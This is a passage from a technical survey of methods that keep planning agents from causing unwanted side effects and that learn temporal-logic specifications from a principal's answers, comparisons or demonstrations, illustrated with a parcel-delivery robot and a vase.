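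Their method builds on *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), in which an agent's reward also depends on the future rewards that others can expect. In the newer method, this expectation depends on what the other person has observed as well as on the state of the world. When the robot finishes, it receives an additional reward proportional to the expected value of V(h, s), where h is what the person has observed, s is the final state, and V is the total future reward the person will get.

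They tested this in a simulated kitchen where every action costs 1. The robot cooks a meal with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. A person then comes in to fetch either the utensils or the dishes, but can't see into closed cupboards and hasn't seen what the robot did. One robot considered only its own task. Another considered the person but assumed that they could see everything. The table gives the extra loss to the person:

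| Situation | Robot considers only its task | Robot assumes the person sees everything | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: as A, but person checks only one cupboard | never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| D: a sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: a cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In A to C, the first robot put everything into the cupboard that was quickest for itself. The second put everything where the person could reach it in the fewest steps, but the person didn't know to look there. The robot with the new method put each item back in its original place, at a cost of 4 to itself. In D, the other two robots knocked over the sign and the person slipped. In E, they left the cupboard open. The person correctly believed there was food inside, but didn't know it had expired, and got sick after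 eating it. Keeping people's beliefs true is therefore not always enough to protect them.

The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, so the experiments don't show that a robot could learn them. The method has no explicit representation of beliefs, and it penalises a false belief only if the belief makes the person worse off. A temporal formula over the propositions of the parcel model can't refer to beliefs unless the modeller adds propositions for them.

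### Side effects that depend on the whole history

Some changes matter only if they happen often. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles. Its passenger may tolerate this now and then, but not if the car keeps splashing pedestrians. Comparing the state at the end of the trip with a baseline would not help, because that state doesn't show how often the car splashed someone.

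LTL can express some of these conditions. For example, `G (splash → X G ¬splash)` forbids a second splash over infinite traces. But in one of the paper's experiments, a mild side effect occurs if the car drives fast through puddles, with no pedestrians nearby, for more than 25% of its route. No single LTL formula can express this condition for routes of every length, because any LTL formula can be translated into an automaton with finitely many states, and such an automaton can't compare two counts that grow without limit.

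Srivastava and colleagues learn an approximate automaton from examples:

1. People or other sources of feedback label complete runs as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.
2. An algorithm learns a finite-state controller that reads a run and predicts its label.
3. A planner combines this controller with the model of the environment. It then looks for a policy that keeps side effects below a set frequency without losing more than a set amount on the original task.

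The learned controller with seven states labelled 89% of test runs correctly in the driving task, and the one with eight states labelled 91% correctly in a task where a robot pushes a box and may dirty a rug. The original policies caused severe side effects in every simulated drive and in 95% of the box-pushing runs. When the planner could give up 20% of performance on the original task, the new policies caused none in 10,000 simulations of either task. When it could give up only 15%, it found no solution for the box task. An earlier method that considers only single actions still caused severe side effects in at least 94% of runs in nearly every test.

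### Variables that the model lacks

Like frame conditions, all these methods can protect only what the model represents. If the model has no variable for scratches, a planner that minimises changes will scratch the vase whenever doing so avoids a change that the model does represent. The planner also can't preserve another agent's goal of having an unscratched vase.

Hand-written planning models often leave out such variables. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) that models learned from data could make the problem both worse and easier to solve. People who write a model have to think about what its actions do. A user who receives a learned model may not know which variables it contains or what they mean, and may expect the planner to fill gaps in the goal with common sense. But a learned model may also have variables for many things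 the user never considered, and a planner can then protect them without being told to.

This works only if the learning algorithm keeps that information. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise therefore want such algorithms to learn more effects of each action than any particular task requires. They also call for new benchmarks, because the standard planning competitions treat the goal as a complete description of what the user wants. But a larger model would slow planning, as the storage problems with irrelevant objects showed.

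### Recent work on learning agents

In agents that learn from rewards, the designer usually multiplies the penalty for side effects by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. If λ is too small, the agent accepts the side effects, and if it is too large, the agent may do nothing useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises attainable utility preservation by adjusting λ while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also allows any scoring function in place of the agent's estimates of future reward, though someone still has to choose one that registers the side effects.

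According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most studies of language-model agents look for side effects only during evaluation. The paper addresses side effects during training and compares several ways of learning from negative examples, which show the model what not to do. When tested on new tasks in which the user's instructions left the intended contact ambiguous, none of the trained models had learned to ask which one the user meant.

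## Finding out which satisfying plan the principal wants

An agent can ask the principal which plan they want instead of relying on a general rule about costs or side effects. Someone who can't write a temporal formula may still be able to say whether a particular run is acceptable or which of two runs they prefer. Researchers have built several procedures that use such judgements, but they have mostly tested these with simulated answers, which don't show how well people would answer the questions.

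### Asking about traces on which formulas disagree

Suppose two candidate formulas both fit everything the principal has said so far. If a trace satisfies one and violates the other, the principal's verdict on that trace eliminates one of them. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this idea to learn LTLf formulas from a teacher who knows what they want but can't write the formula:

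1. The teacher labels some initial traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The learner lists the formulas up to a certain size that agree with these labels, and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival from the list and looks for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it discards the rival.
4. Otherwise the teacher labels the trace, and the learner deletes every formula that disagrees with the label. If this deletes the hypothesis, the rival replaces it.
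5. The learner stops when no rivals remain.

In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the learner's hypothesis is `G (pickup → F X deliver)`, which allows further pickups before the delivery. The learner shows the teacher a trace with two pickups followed by one delivery, and the teacher rejects it. The learner reaches the right formula after 16 labelled traces.

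Each answer eliminates at least one formula and often many. Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, with a program as the teacher. The learner started with ten labelled traces and needed an average of 6.2 more if it could show any trace, or 2.5 more if it could show only traces possible in a simulated environment. In all 180 runs, it found a formula equivalent to the target, at least on the traces it could show.

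This required comparing the hypothesis with every rival. A version that stopped when the three top-ranked rivals produced no question succeeded in as few as 64 of 100 runs with unrestricted traces and 40 of 80 in the environments. In the environments, 60 random test runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas.

The target formulas were small, with at most three propositions, and the learner was given their size to within one symbol. Allowing slightly larger formulas in one run produced 31.4 million candidates and used 3.4 GB of memory.

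The simulated teacher also never mislabelled a trace. A person who mislabelled one would eliminate the formula they wanted, and the learner would not restore it. Roy and Huang leave human users and noisy labels to future work, but they did test wrong hints. The learner can ask for a hint, such as whether something required is missing. Correct hints reduced the number of labelled traces by up to 16% when the learner used them to narrow the search. Wrong hints used this way lowered the success rate to between 54% and 74%, but they did not prevent success when the learner used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first.

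If the learner shows only possible traces, the principal doesn't have to judge absurd ones, but the answers can fail to separate formulas that lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the learner can show only the parcel robot's four complete plans. The principal accepts AROUND and TIDY, and rejects DIRECT and LATE because they break the vase. `G ¬vase_broken` fits these answers, but so does `F door_open`, because the vase stays whole in exactly those plans in which the robot opens the door. The two formulas are equally short, so a tie-breaking rule determines which one the learner returns. In another building, a robot that had learned `F door_open` might open a door for no reason and still break a vase. The principal's judgement of an impossible trace, in which the robot delivers the parcel with the door shut and the vase whole, would distinguish the formulas.

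### Learning from pairwise comparisons

Labels don't show which of two acceptable plans the principal prefers. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) learn a preference automaton, which ranks traces but may leave some pairs incomparable. The input is a list of pairs of traces, each with one of three answers: one trace is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable.

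The algorithm first groups traces that are equally good according to the answers, either directly or by implication. It then orders the groups by the stated preferences and those that follow from them. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Next, it builds a tree with one state for each prefix of a trace in the sample. Finally, it merges states wherever this doesn't force traces from different groups into the same state.

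Deciding whether an automaton with at most k states fits a given sample is NP-complete. The merging algorithm takes only polynomial time, and Rahmani and Fu prove that it finds the smallest correct automaton if the sample is rich enough. Among other things, the sample must cover every transition of the true automaton and include comparisons that distinguish its states.

Their main test concerns a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. The worst outcomes are pollinating nothing, only daisies or only orchids. In between are two outcomes that the supervisor doesn't rank against each other, which are pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids. A program generated random traces and answered the comparisons. The table shows how many of ten samples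 led to the correct automaton:

| Traces in the sample | Each compared with a third of the sample | Each compared with half of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

Comparing each of 200 traces with half of the sample takes at least 10,000 answers. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 28 hours to convey a ranking of four outcomes, which they could probably write down in a few minutes. A learner that chose its comparisons carefully might need far fewer answers, but this one works with a fixed sample.

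People would also have to answer consistently. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no preference automaton fits their answers. A single mistaken answer of "equally good" can join two groups and erase the preference between them. The algorithm treats two groups as incomparable if the answers imply no order between them, so it can't distinguish a lack of preference from a question nobody asked.

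### Inferring a formula from demonstrations

The principal could instead show the robot what to do. But a demonstration of TIDY satisfies `F delivered`, `G ¬vase_broken`, `F door_open` and even `true`, so it doesn't show which of these the principal wants. Learners therefore often use examples of unacceptable behaviour as well, and look for the smallest formula that separates the two sets. Many formulas may still fit, and choosing the smallest is another tie-breaking rule, which can leave out requirements that the examples don't force the learner to include.

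Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, consider demonstrations with recording errors, such as those from a faulty sensor. The user supplies recordings of acceptable and unacceptable traces and a limit k on the number of wrong truth values in each. Their tool lists every trace that could have produced each recording. With k = 1, DIRECT's trace of 25 truth values gives 26 possibilities, which are the recorded trace and the 25 traces that differ from it in one value. The tool searches for the smallest formula that is satisfied by at least one possible trace for each acceptable recording and violated by at least one for each unacceptable recording. These conditions need not hold for a set share of the recordings.

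In ten tests, the researchers generated traces from a known formula, corrupted them and compared three learners on the corrupted traces. Four of the tests used the rule `G ((hot ∧ occupied) → X ac_on)`, which requires the air conditioning to be on one step after the room is hot and occupied. In three of these four, the new method returned `G (ac_on → occupied)`. The returned formula reverses the direction of the rule, and a controller that never turns on the air conditioning satisfies it.

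None of the ten formulas that the new method learned is equivalent to the true one. Fahim and colleagues still judge them closer to the truth overall than the other learners' formulas, but describe the results as preliminary. For `G ¬x₀`, which forbids x₀ at every step, one of the older learners returned `G x₀`, which requires x₀ at every step.

The user can also list propositions that the formula must contain. In the air-conditioning tests, the list contained `ac_on` and `occupied`, and none of the formulas learned with this list mentions heat. The principal might therefore still have to name the vase to protect it.

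### Letting the principal choose a plan

A diverse planner produces several plans and lets the principal pick one, so nobody has to infer a formula. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that needs only a simulator of the world. The user supplies a goal, a cost limit, the number of plans and the features that distinguish plans. The planner finds a plan, describes its features in an LTL formula, excludes other plans that satisfy it and searches again.

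In the experiments, the features were a plan's cost or game score and the order in which it achieved its goals. The 1,358 problems came from planning benchmarks, a puzzle game and simulated attacks on computer networks. The planner had 30 minutes for each task. A simpler planner, which avoided repeating a plan but did not try to vary its features, served as the baseline:

| Plans requested | Problems the diverse planner solved | Problems both planners solved | Different behaviours found, diverse planner | Different behaviours found, baseline |
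|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 193 | 142 | 281 | 239 |
| 5 | 108 | 104 | 452 | 252 |
| 10 | 78 | 73 | 537 | 195 |
| 100 | 33 | 32 | 317 | 146 |

The last two columns count behaviours only on the problems that both planners solved. Many of the problems were hard for this kind of search, since the baseline solved only 434 even when asked for a single plan. Nobody chose among the plans, so the experiments measure variety, not whether the planner offered a plan that somebody wanted.

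If cost is the only feature, DIRECT, AROUND and TIDY all count as different. But the planner searches breadth-first, so a principal who asks for two plans will probably see DIRECT and AROUND, not TIDY. Another four-step route that breaks a mirror would count as the same behaviour as DIRECT, so the planner would show only one of them. Adding the state of the vase as a feature would make the planner look for both plans that break the vase and plans that leave it intact, but a domain expert has to add it. The principal's choice also applies only to this delivery, so unlike a learned formula it doesn't tell the robot what to do in the next building.

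### Asking which changes are allowed

The agent can also ask about variables directly. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of the world into those the agent may change (free), those it must not change (locked), and those it doesn't yet know whether it may change (unknown). The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user gives permission. The parcel robot would therefore leave the vase alone even if nobody had mentioned it, as long as the model contained it.

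Zhang and colleagues' agent works out the best policy for different sets of permissions, and asks the user only about unknown features that at least one of these policies would change. They reject asking about every unknown feature as "unbearably tedious". In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door or moving one of two boxes. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or an outer door, because no best policy changes them.

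If the agent may ask only once, about k features, it chooses the question by minimax regret. Let C be the set of unknown features that the user would allow the agent to change. After asking about a set Q, the agent may change only the free features and those in both Q and C. Let u(Q, C) be the value of its best policy under these limits. The maximum regret of Q is the most that the agent could lose by asking Q instead of some other question Q′:

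MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

The agent asks the question with the lowest maximum regret.

Suppose the parcel robot doesn't know whether it may change the vase, the door or the chair. A delivery is worth 20 minus the number of steps, and standing still is worth 0. DIRECT is then worth 16 and needs permission for the vase. AROUND is worth 14 and needs permission for both the door and the chair. If the robot can ask about two features, the regrets are:

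| Question | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| vase and door | only the door and the chair may change, so the robot misses AROUND | 14 |
| vase and chair | only the door and the chair may change, so the robot misses AROUND | 14 |
| door and chair | only the vase may change, so the robot misses DIRECT | 16 |

The robot asks about the vase and one of the other two features. If the principal wants to keep the vase whole, the robot then stands still, even though it might have received permission for AROUND if it had asked about the door and the chair instead. Minimax regret depends only on the worst case, not on how likely each answer is.

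A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), takes these probabilities into account. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Suppose the principal would allow a change to the vase with probability 0.1, and to the door and the chair with probability 0.9 each. If the robot starts with the door and chooses its later questions well, it needs 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if it starts with the vase. Finding the best order is intractable in general, but Zhang and colleagues report that their faster approximate method comes close to it.

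With simple yes-or-no permissions, neither method would select TIDY. Both count temporary changes, so TIDY needs the same permissions as AROUND and takes longer. If the principal allows the robot to open the door, the robot will also leave it open. The 2018 paper mentions permissions with conditions, such as leaving interior doors open only while exterior doors stay closed, but its main method doesn't use them.

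### What the principal can see

The principal's answers depend on what the tool shows them. Suppose it asks them to compare DIRECT with AROUND and shows only `delivered`, `in_lab` and `door_open`. In DIRECT, the parcel arrives at step 4 and the door stays shut. In AROUND, it arrives at step 6 and the door is left open. The principal chooses DIRECT. If the tool also shows `vase_broken`, they choose AROUND. Their preference about the vase is the same in both cases, but they can express it only when the tool shows `vase_broken`.

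The learner also needs a proposition for the vase:

| Does the display show the vase? | Does the learner use `vase_broken`? | What the learner may infer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the principal wants to protect the vase |
| yes | no | the principal likes open doors or slow deliveries |
| no | yes | the principal accepts broken vases |
| no | no | nothing about the vase |

The most dangerous mistake is to hide from the principal a variable that the learner uses, because the learner then treats the principal's ignorance as consent. If the display shows the vase but the learner has no proposition for it, consistent answers can look contradictory, because the principal may accept one run and reject another over the vase when the learner records the same trace for both.

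Even when both include the vase, one comparison doesn't establish why the principal prefers a plan, because DIRECT and AROUND also differ in the door, the chair and the number of steps. A principal who chooses AROUND probably cares about the vase, but the learner needs further comparisons to rule out a preference for open doors.

None of these methods will produce a question about something that appears in neither the display nor the model, such as a scratch on the vase. No distinguishing query can separate a run with the scratch from one without it, and a diverse planner has no feature that differs between them. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot already has the relevant features and that the human understands them.

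A principal who watches the robot, or inspects the vase afterwards, may notice the scratch without being asked. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) proposes learning from user feedback when agents are unaware of their side effects, as when a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. Roy and Huang include the question "Does anything happen that should not happen?", which lets the teacher mention such things. But the learner needs the answer as a formula over its existing propositions, so it cannot use a complaint about the scratch until somebody adds the proposition `vase_scratched`.

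Interpreting open answers is also difficult. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people without training in logic ask about an agent's behaviour. In pilot studies, participants' free-text questions varied in detail and were often too ambiguous for a formal system, so the developers gave users a form based on common specification patterns. A similar form would make the principal's complaints easier to translate, but it would need a way to describe the scratch.
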